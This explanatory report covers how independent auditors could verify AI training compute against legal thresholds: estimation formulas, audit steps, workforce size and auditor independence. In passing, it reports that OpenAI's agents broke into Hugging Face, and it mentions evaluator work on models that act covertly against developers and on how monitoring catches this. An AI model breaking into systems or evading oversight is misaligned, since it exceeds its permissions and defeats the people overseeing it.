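# Where a qualified workforce of AI training compute auditors could come from

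## What a training compute auditor checks and needs to know

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, took roughly 4×10^25 FLOP to train. Developers calculate this figure for their own planning, and some now have to report it because several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A compute auditor is an independent person who checks the reported figure against evidence such as purchase records, machine logs, electricity readings and the model's design. The work requires knowledge of large computer clusters, model training and assurance (stating, as an outsider, how confident one is that a report is free of material error), and no established profession combines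 all three.

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for how capable a model will be, which they cannot measure in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Models that take more compute to train tend to perform better. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so the rules fall on the companies with the most money. They also acknowledge that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. The Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, the later stage that sharpens particular skills such as reasoning. Some newer systems also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which does not count towards training compute.

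### The legal thresholds

The main European rule is in the EU's AI Act. Under the text in force on 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025). The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one of its criteria for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

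California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define which models they cover, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The EU may raise its threshold too, since the Commission can amend it without a new act of parliament, and Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, but that the Commission had not committed to a change.

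### Two ways of estimating the figure

In an annex to its 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission describes two methods and lets providers choose between them, or use another. One works from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, H is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, U is utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieved, on average) and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time moving data through memory and waiting for one another. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

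The other method works from the model's architecture and its training data. For the most common kind of language model it comes down to

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six has a simple origin. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to see how each parameter should change costs about four more. Some models switch on only part of themselves for each token, and for those P covers the active parameters alone. The formula also leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the texts. In the case of Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

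An invented but realistic run shows how much can hang on one input. Suppose a developer uses 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 2×10^15 operations per second, for 90 days:

16,000 × 2×10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.49×10^26 FLOP at full speed

- at 40% utilisation: about 9.95×10^25 FLOP
- at 45% utilisation: about 1.12×10^26 FLOP

The run crosses 10^26 at a utilisation of about 40.2%. Both 40% and 45% are ordinary values, and a developer with poor records could defend either in good faith, but under a 10^26 threshold only 45% would bring legal duties. The choice between them would not matter under the EU threshold of 10^25, because utilisation would have to fall to about 4% before this run dropped below it.

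The auditor also needs to check the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, can perform close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Using the 8-bit peak for a run that used 16-bit numbers, without adjusting the utilisation, doubles the compute estimate. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the number format affects the total only through the chip's speed.

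An auditor who is allowed to see the inputs can use the architecture method to settle a dispute about utilisation. If the model in the example had one trillion active parameters, 9.95×10^25 FLOP would correspond to about 16.6 trillion training tokens and 1.12×10^26 FLOP to about 18.7 trillion. The developer should know which token count is right. However, a correction for text length as large as the one for Llama 3.1 would raise the lower compute figure to about 1.06×10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold.

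### The audit, step by step

Erben and colleagues note that no standardised method exists for measuring training compute across different architectures and ways of training. The steps below are therefore reconstructed from proposals for measuring and verifying compute, and follow the usual order for checking any reported total.

The auditor first determines which runs count. The Commission's general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute another model used to generate training data if those data are not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out tests of the finished model, exploratory research, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. Two competent people can reach different totals from the same records because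 the boundary is disputed. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data, partly because an outsider can hardly tell which model generated a dataset, though they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count.

In the invented run, the 40% figure falls short of 10^26 FLOP by less than 5×10^23 FLOP. The Commission's examples include a one-billion-parameter language model that took more compute than that, so omitting even a fairly small job could determine whether the total reaches 10^26. Other omissions are trivial. Erben and colleagues estimated that one late training stage of Tülu 405B, which researchers made by training Llama 3.1 further, took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly five orders of magnitude less than the original model's training. An auditor needs machine learning knowledge to tell which omissions matter, and assurance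 skills to make sure the list of jobs is complete.

Next the auditor has to establish how many chips the developer had, preferably from someone other than the team that wrote the report. The auditor checks purchase and delivery records and inspects the machines if the developer owns the chips, and checks the cloud company's records if it rents them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing information and basic technical data, which cloud companies already hold, would probably be enough to distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate its compute, without access to the customer's code or data. One cloud company's records may be incomplete, because a developer can split its work among several, and they are not very independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as some do. Records of available capacity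 also give only an upper bound on the compute used in any one run. For this step, the auditor needs the assurance skill of reconciling two sets of records and enough knowledge of cluster engineering to recognise what kind of chip an invoice refers to and how fast it is.

A provider may not have used every chip it has, so the auditor checks the logs of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The logs show which chips worked on which job and for how long. If the number of chips changed during the run, the Commission has providers apply the hardware formula to each period separately and add up the results. If 4,000 of the 16,000 chips in the example had left the job for the last 30 days, the total at 45% utilisation would drop from 1.12×10^26 to about 1.03×10^26 FLOP.

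Reading such logs takes experience in cluster engineering. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so they would let developers submit averages instead of a log for every chip. But failures are unlikely to explain a large discrepancy. During the training of Llama 3, they occurred about every three hours and lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Logs are harder to interpret when a chip runs two programs at once, because the utilisation reading does not separate them.

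Somebody could also have edited the logs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for inspecting training runs, assumes that a developer may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. Most developers may never do this, but an auditor needs to know enough about information security to rule it out by checking who had permission to change the logs, whether copies exist elsewhere, and whether the timestamps agree.

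Electricity use gives auditors a check that doesn't rely on computing records. A cluster at work draws far more power than an idle one, and the AI Act already requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring hardware hours from energy use and comparing the resulting compute estimate with the developer's own. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research problem how to predict the best utilisation a given job can achieve on a given cluster, and the power it should draw at that utilisation. For now, power records may reveal a run that lasted a month longer than reported, but they are unlikely to distinguish 40% utilisation from 45%. Interpreting them again requires cluster engineering skills, with some knowledge of electrical metering.

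The auditor then uses these inputs to recompute the total, ideally by both methods. The calculation is simple multiplication, but interpreting a gap between the two results is harder, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues treat a gap as evidence of non-compliance only if it is more than tenfold. They also suggest taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which gives somewhat more weight to the lower one. For estimates of 9.95×10^25 and 1.12×10^26, the harmonic mean is about 1.05×10^26. Part of a gap can come from differences in what is counted. Developers often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, and the Commission lets them exclude the repeats, so a utilisation figure from hardware counters that include the repeats will overstate the reportable total.

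Agreement between the two methods does not prove that the reported figures are true, because a developer could invent a consistent set of chips, hours, parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing submitted figures would not detect fraudulent reporting, and they think direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. The need for this access is the best argument for having compute auditors, since a regulator can already do the arithmetic on submitted figures itself.

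The auditor's last tasks are judging error and writing the report. The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and expects the provider to document its assumptions. For an estimate of 9.95×10^25 FLOP, that is a range of about 7.0×10^25 to 1.29×10^26, so the estimate could satisfy the Commission without establishing whether the run was above or below 10^26. In financial reporting, an error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. By the same reasoning, an error of half of one percent is material here, whereas an error of 30% in a run of 5×10^26 FLOP might not be. The auditor has to decide whether an error is material, seek better evidence when the estimate is close to the threshold, and report what the evidence supports, including any part of the figure that remains uncertain.

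### Four groups of skills

The skills fall into four groups, based on the kind of person likely to have them. This grouping is inferred from the steps above, not from any published job description.

| Skill group | What the auditor must be able to do | Steps where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Trace a total back to source documents, test for omissions, decide which errors are material, word a conclusion and stand by it | Scope, chip inventory, judgement of error, report |
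| Cluster engineering | Identify chips and their peak speeds, read scheduler and utilisation logs, relate power draw to workload | Chip inventory, logs, power records |
| Machine learning | Tell which jobs fed into the final model, derive an operation count from an architecture, recognise an implausible utilisation | Scope, recomputation |
| Information security | Judge whether anyone could have altered the records, and inspect confidential material without leaking it | Logs, and any step that involves trade secrets |

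An auditor needs more depth in some subjects than in others. An auditor does not need to be able to design a frontier model (one near the largest scale and highest capability of the day), and much of the machine learning involved is careful bookkeeping about training stages. Cluster engineering seems harder to learn from books, because it depends on having seen how large clusters behave when things go wrong.

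Better tools could change what auditors check and need to know. Under Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of the training process, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to verify that the record leads to the copies saved by a random sample of chips. Total training compute is first on his list of properties that inspectors could establish this way. Baker and colleagues add devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and power meters whose readings inspectors would compare with the declared work. Auditors with such tools would depend less on the developer's paperwork and more on secure hardware, so information security expertise would matter more. Many of the tools do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a developer determined to cheat.

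Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the declared uses of large-scale compute from searching for undeclared ones, which extends to satellite images, chip sales and national intelligence. A compute auditor in the sense used here does the checking, starting from a developer's report. The auditor should notice if a large block of chip time in the developer's own cluster is unexplained, but cannot be expected to find a data center the developer has hidden.

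### How the job differs from testing models

Compute auditors and AI evaluators do different jobs, though people outside the field easily confuse them. Evaluators test what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, which requires access to the model. A compute auditor determines how many operations went into training and can do so without using the model. Baker and colleagues likewise distinguish verifying a developer's account of its computing from verifying evaluation results. The two jobs share some knowledge of machine learning, but evaluators have little reason to learn how to read a scheduler log or reconcile an invoice, so someone skilled at finding dangerous behaviour may be unable to do either.

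Model evaluators are also more established as a group than compute auditors. The Commission's guidelines describe an ecosystem of external model evaluators that is still developing and likely to use inconsistent methods at first. The annex has providers estimate and document their own training compute, with no role for an outside auditor. The regulator's early attention has also been on other subjects. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and compliance on copyright and training data.

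Judging by this literature, dedicated compute auditing is still a proposal rather than an occupation. Shavit, Heim and colleagues, and Erben and colleagues all describe what inspectors, cloud companies or regulators could do. Staff at regulators, consultancies or research institutes may already do parts of the work under other titles. The first recruits for the full job will have to come from neighbouring fields, and most will bring only one or two of the four groups of skills.

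## How many auditors a handful of developers would need

Between five and perhaps twenty companies train models large enough for a law to impose duties based on the compute used. Under the illustrative assumptions below, about 15 full-time auditors could cover ten such companies. The number rises into the hundreds only if inspectors work permanently at the data centers.

### Counting the clients

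Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They come from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. The list stops at mid-2025, so the true count is almost certainly higher now.

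The count of models over the threshold is also uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and it names another 22 models that might be over the threshold. When a developer has published too little, Epoch often infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An auditor with access to the developer's records would not have to rely on such estimates.

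Far fewer models on the list pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above the threshold, but its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to National Law Review. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that this covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also states that no current model meets the compute threshold, which conflicts with Epoch's figure for Grok-3, so its count is better read as a judgement about which companies the law is meant to cover. An undated count by the United States Studies Centre found three models that met both the compute and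 revenue tests.

The number of models will probably grow much faster than the number of developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research centre GovAI, gives 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Neither forecast implies that hundreds of companies will need an auditor, and in Epoch's low scenario only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs.

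### Laws and pledges that create demand

A developer has little reason to buy an audit unless a law, a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit gives it one. Several governments have started to give developers such reasons, but almost all of these reasons concern safety practices, not compute figures.

| Law or pledge | Main dates | Does it require an audit? | Does it cover training compute figures? |
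|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for approved auditors due by 1 May 2027 | No | Not specifically |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | No, it regulates who may audit | Possibly, where compliance with state law depends on the figure |
| California order N-9-26 | Signed 18 September 2026 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year | Indirectly at most, since the subject is compliance |
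| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Not in force; would require testing | Testing a model does not check its compute |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Not of compute | Yes, but providers make the estimate themselves |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | No, it concerns safety controls |

The entries on compute are partly inferred from what each measure is about. A legal summary on Mondaq describes the two California laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register, bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, and restricts the use of people who recently worked for the client. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. The incentive is legal protection, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's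 having had an audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. A developer close to 10^26 operations has to know whether SB 53 applies to it, so an auditor could reasonably examine how the developer counts compute. Mondaq mentions no explicit duty for auditors to do so.

Order N-9-26 brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the register. The order also convened four outside experts to advise on stronger rules, including whether to place auditors on site at frontier developers. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The official announcement came two days later, in Governor of California's *Governor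 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It summarises the report's main proposals, which are that the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News adds that licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, which may be soon. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

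CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists one recommendation that does concern compute, a duty for developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute and might be harder to audit, because somebody would have to sort chip time by purpose. But auditing it would require the same people, those who can read a scheduler log and tell one kind of job from another.

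Illinois is the only American state in the table with a binding audit requirement. Tam's overview of American rules, *United States* (November 2026), describes annual independent compliance audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), counts Illinois among the states whose frameworks followed California's SB 53, under which companies disclose their safety practices and government bodies check the claims. An Illinois auditor might therefore use a compute figure to decide whether the law covers a model, then spend nearly all the time on other things.

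The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would write testing requirements into law, and in September one of its supporters in the House called for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Tam notes that no congressional proposal for mandatory audits has become law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, is voluntary.

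The accord has nevertheless produced some work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and cited its commitments under the accord. The four will study whether models work covertly against their developers, how well monitoring catches bad behaviour, and similar questions. They may see source code, training data and unfinished models. All four are AI evaluators, and none of the assignments ITPro describes involves recomputing a training compute total.

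Auditors could still check compute as part of a broader audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, and lists compute allocation among the confidential information they should see. A compute auditor would then be one specialist on a larger team, and demand for compute auditors would depend on demand for safety audits. Demand could also come from the EU, where the compute figure already has direct legal consequences, but only if the Commission stopped accepting providers' own estimates without an outside check.

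### An illustrative headcount

Suppose that some regulator did require compute audits. The number of full-time auditors is then a simple division:

FTE = person-days of audit work ÷ 180

One auditor can spend 180 days a year on audits. That is about 260 weekdays, minus 35 for leave and public holidays and 45 for training, administration and gaps between jobs.

We assume there are ten developers, which is between Brookings's five to eight and Epoch's 12, and that each finishes two large training runs a year. We also assume that auditing each run takes 60 person-days, for example four people working for three weeks, and that an annual review of each developer's chip inventory, record-keeping and security takes 150 person-days, or five people for six weeks.

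- training runs: 10 × 2 × 60 = 1,200 person-days
- annual reviews: 10 × 150 = 1,500 person-days
- total: 2,700 ÷ 180 = 15 FTE

The person-days are assumptions, because nobody has published a record of a full compute audit. The figure of twenty runs a year has some support, because Epoch's median projection is for about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP during 2026.

Resident inspectors would work full time at a data center and watch what its chips are doing. Four at each of 40 sites would add 160 people to the model's estimate, bringing the total to 175. The table shows how the total changes under different assumptions.

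| Assumptions | FTE |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 |
| Four runs per developer instead of two | 22 |
| 120 person-days per run instead of 60 | 22 |
| 300 person-days per annual review instead of 150 | 23 |
| 20 developers instead of ten | 30 |
| All four of these changes at once | 87 |
| Starting case plus one resident inspector at each of 40 sites | 55 |
| Starting case plus four resident inspectors at each of 40 sites | 175 |

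The number of auditors needed depends most on whether inspectors are resident. Full residency adds 160 FTE, while doubling every other input at once produces 87 FTE, about half as many. Even if developers trained 68 models above 10^26 FLOP a year, the average rate in Epoch's median projection from 2027 to 2030, the same ten companies would need only about 31 auditors.

The case for resident auditors depends on which violations the regulator is worried about. An auditor who visits after a training run can check the declared compute total against purchase records and logs, while a resident could notice an undeclared run in progress or see somebody replacing machines. None of the measures above requires inspectors at data centers. California's idea of placing auditors on site concerns the developers' labs, and four people at each of ten developers would add 40 FTE, not 160.

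Demand for auditors would also sometimes exceed the average of 15. If ten of the year's 20 runs finished in the same month, auditing them within that month's 20 working days would take 30 people. Auditing all 20 runs would occupy only six or seven people if the work were spread evenly over the year. The 15 people would have to cover four groups of skills, so there might be only three or four cluster engineers in the whole profession. If two of them resigned, audits would stop or get worse.

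### Why another estimate runs to hundreds

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues give a much larger estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), concluding that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the United States may need hundreds of full-time staff to audit advanced AI. They looked at nine existing auditing regimes, mostly American, including aircraft certification, medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the annual reports of public companies.

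The calculation for each comparison industry starts with an estimate of how many people the responsible public body employs on auditing. It then scales that number to the size of the US AI industry, taken to be $25 billion a year. As a hypothetical example, an agency with 800 audit staff overseeing an industry with revenue of $100 billion would correspond to 200 staff for AI.

Stein and colleagues then asked which of the nine industries AI most resembles. They ranked the industries by how far a few companies dominate the market and by how critical the audits are, which combines the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking claims and the sensitivity of the information. Where both are high, public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves and employ more people for it. They judged that advanced AI may belong with those industries, and the estimate of hundreds is based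 on that comparison.

They call it a "first, simplistic estimate", mainly because the size of an industry does not necessarily track the demand for audits. If AI revenue rose tenfold while the ten developers in the headcount model still trained the same 20 models, scaling by revenue would require ten times as many auditors for the same work. The estimate also depends on the jurisdiction and on a contested judgement about how dangerous AI is. The case studies record how many people agencies employ, not whether that is enough to do the job well.

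The two estimates are also for different jobs. Stein and colleagues cover governance, security and model testing, and assume that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. They mention audits of computing resources only as an emerging type outside their classification. So 15 compute auditors and several hundred AI auditors of all kinds could both be right. The total of 175 with resident inspectors is close to their range only because of the assumption about 40 sites.

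### Too few clients for an ordinary audit firm

A profession of 15 people costs little to fund, but it is hard to keep independent. The most obvious problem is fee dependence, the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client. A firm that cannot afford to lose a client may hesitate to report something the client dislikes. Rules for financial auditors commonly treat a share of 10% or 15% as a warning sign.

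If a firm's income comes entirely from equal fees from *n* clients, each client provides 1/*n* of it. The firm needs at least ten clients to keep each one's share to 10%, and at least seven to keep it under 15%, since six would provide 16.7% each. In the illustrative market of ten developers, one firm would have to audit all of them to meet the 10% limit. With eight companies, the top of Brookings's range, even a monopoly would exceed that limit, getting 12.5% of its income from each. If one of ten clients pays twice as much as each of the others, its share rises to 18%.

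A monopoly would have its own problem, since nobody could replace the firm if it did poor work. But if three firms divide the ten developers, each firm has three or four clients and gets 25% to 33% of its income from each one, so losing a client could be ruinous. A developer in the model generates 270 person-days of audit work a year, enough for one and a half auditors. A firm with three such clients has work for four or five auditors, and when one client leaves, it must find other work for a third of them or let them go.

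The same arithmetic discourages firms from training auditors. If a new auditor needs six months to learn the job, the firm gives up about 90 working days per recruit. Training five takes 450 days, more than the work one developer's audits provide in a year and a half. The firm recovers this time only if both its auditors and its clients stay, and few other companies currently pay for this combination of skills.

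AI evaluators already feel pressure from having few clients. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

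An auditor can have a financial tie to a developer even without an ordinary fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR used about $400,000 of usage credits that OpenAI paid for to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that access and computing resources can also make an auditor dependent, though it doesn't prove that an evaluator softened a finding. The risk applies to compute auditors because they need plenty of access.

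### The lesson from credit ratings

Critics of a private market for AI audits often point to credit-rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a debt is to be repaid. Scholl sets out the argument in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency would not give the top grade, the bank could take its business to another that would. Government approval did not keep the agencies strict, because a strict agency lost customers at once, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the firm.

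Scholl expects the same from licensed AI auditors. They would lose clients by behaving well, and the harm from a bad audit would fall mostly on other people. He also doesn't think reputation is a reliable defence. Arthur Andersen's customers abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited, but the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

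The analogy fits compute auditing only in part. A credit rating is a forecast about whether borrowers will pay, so an agency can always blame a wrong one on bad luck. A compute total describes a run that has already happened, and a second auditor can check it against the same records. This makes it harder to pass off a run of 5×10^26 FLOP as one of 5×10^25. Near a threshold, though, an auditor can still favour a client without reporting a figure that is clearly wrong. In the previous section's hypothetical run, the choice between 40% and 45% utilisation decided whether the American laws applied, and an auditor could defend either, so the developer would have good reason to look for one who preferred 40%.

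The usual way to keep developers from favouring lenient auditors is to stop them from choosing their own. If a public body assigns auditors, at random or in rotation, a strict auditor does not lose the next job to a lenient one. According to CalMatters, California's experts recommended that the state consider assigning auditors this way and licensing them, with the power to revoke the licences of those who lacked independence or technical skill.

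Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. That is a serious drawback for tests of dangerous behaviour, where nobody yet knows the best method. It seems less serious for compute audits, where the arithmetic is settled and the regulator mainly needs auditors to apply the same rules to everyone. The small pool of auditors is a harder problem, because if there are three firms and one has a conflict of interest, random assignment can only choose between the other two.

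### Pooled money and other work

Developers would still pay their auditors even if someone else assigned them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and standardising contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

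A pooled fund for compute audits could be small. Ten developers would each have to pay for one and a half auditors plus overheads. The fund could pay an audit firm a steady retainer, even in months when no run finishes, which would make it safer for the firm to train people. The firm would still be dependent, because it would need the fund's approval, and the fund's managers may be open to pressure from the companies or politicians who supply its money. But the managers would have less reason than a developer to want a low compute figure.

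California's experts recommended adding a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spending the proceeds on CalCompute, a public computing service. Developers would still pay their auditors directly, and audits would cost more.

Governments can also pay for the work outright. In November, New York launched a state-run testing programme with more than 80 scientists, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The programme takes no fees from developers, but it can study only what they disclose publicly. A compute auditor could do very little with public disclosures alone, because the purchase records and logs are confidential.

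The remaining remedy is for audit firms to have other clients. A firm could audit compute for AI developers and also check security, energy use or equipment records for cloud companies and data-center owners. To keep each of three developers at 10% of its income, it would have to earn 70% from other work. Existing assurance firms could do this most easily. SB 813 already directs the state to let auditors reuse work done under similar standards, such as SOC 2, a common report on a service company's security controls. The other clients must be independent of the developers, because a firm that works for a cloud company in the same corporate group as a developer would still depend on that group for income.

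Peaks would also be easier to staff if auditors had other work the rest of the time. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with agreements in place to appoint them quickly. In the illustrative model, a pool of 30 people could handle a month in which ten runs finished. Over a year, the 2,700 person-days would come to 90 days per person, half of an auditor's working time.

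## Emissions verifiers and financial auditors

Emissions verifiers and financial auditors both tend to work for firms with many clients, which would limit the firms' dependence on any one client's fees. They also know assurance, which engineers seldom learn. They mainly lack experience with computer clusters, which matters much more for some steps of a compute audit than for others.

### How emissions verification resembles compute auditing

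The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) makes power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Allowances cost money, so companies have a reason to report too little, and accredited verifiers check their annual reports. Most operators calculate their emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney:

emissions = fuel burned × energy per tonne of fuel × emission factor

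The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy. A plant that burns 10,000 tonnes of natural gas, at 48 gigajoules per tonne and an emission factor of 0.0561 tonnes per gigajoule, emits about 26,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The hardware method of calculating training compute multiplies chip-hours by operations per chip-hour, just as an emissions calculation multiplies tonnes of fuel by emissions per tonne. The two calculations also rely on similar evidence.

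| Emissions verification | Compute audit |
|---|---|
| Fuel meters and suppliers' invoices | Scheduler logs and cloud bills |
| Energy content and emission factor | Peak chip speed and utilisation |
| Boundary of the installation | Which training runs count |
| Complete list of fuels and emission sources | Complete list of jobs |
| Monitoring plan that the authority has approved | Developer's written method for counting compute |

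Under the European Commission's (2025) rules for ETS verification, verifiers use site visits to check whether the operator has drawn the boundary correctly and listed every emission source. They also decide whether to visit other places, such as a head office where staff process the data. A compute auditor would similarly need to visit both the data center and the office that keeps the logs. Some verifiers have already worked at data centers, because large backup generators can bring a site into the ETS, but they were there to check fuel and had no reason to look at the chips.

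Another ETS check compares the fuel an operator used with the fuel it bought, allowing for stocks. An auditor could do a similar check on the invented training run in the first section, where 16,000 chips can supply at most 34.56 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the logs account for only 28 million, the auditor asks what the chips did for the other 6.56 million. This check needs no adjustment for stocks, because unused chip-hours can't be stored.

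The ETS rules also contain procedures that a compute audit scheme could copy. A verifier can conclude that an emissions report is satisfactory, that it contains material errors, that the evidence was too limited, or that departures from the required method leave too much unclear. If a developer withheld its scheduler logs, an auditor could report that the evidence was too limited without having to accuse anyone of reporting a false figure. Before the verifier issues its own report, a reviewer who took no part in the work must examine the whole file.

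Verifiers normally treat an error as material if it reaches 5% of an installation's emissions, or 2% if the installation emits more than 500,000 tonnes a year. Both limits are far stricter than the 30% margin the Commission allows for estimates of training compute. Even so, a 5% margin around an estimate of 9.95×10^25 FLOP runs from about 9.45×10^25 to 1.04×10^26, which includes the American threshold of 10^26. Verifiers may treat a smaller error as material when its nature or circumstances justify it, and a compute auditor would need the same discretion near a threshold.

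Emissions verification and compute auditing differ most in the rate by which the auditor multiplies the quantity. An emission factor depends mainly on the fuel's chemistry. A laboratory can analyse a sample, and the result for natural gas should fall within a narrow band. Utilisation depends on how well engineers ran a particular training run, and nobody can sample it afterwards. Ordinary values vary so much that a developer could understate its utilisation by a large factor and still report a plausible figure.

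### A small profession

The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a staff paper on the carbon market in 2024, lists 94 verifiers accredited for installations, 17 of them in Germany, and 17 accredited for aviation. Some verifiers may be in both groups, so the two numbers cannot be added. They count organisations, not people, and leave out Italy. The system had 8,704 installations, or about 93 per listed verifier, and including Italy's verifiers would lower that ratio somewhat.

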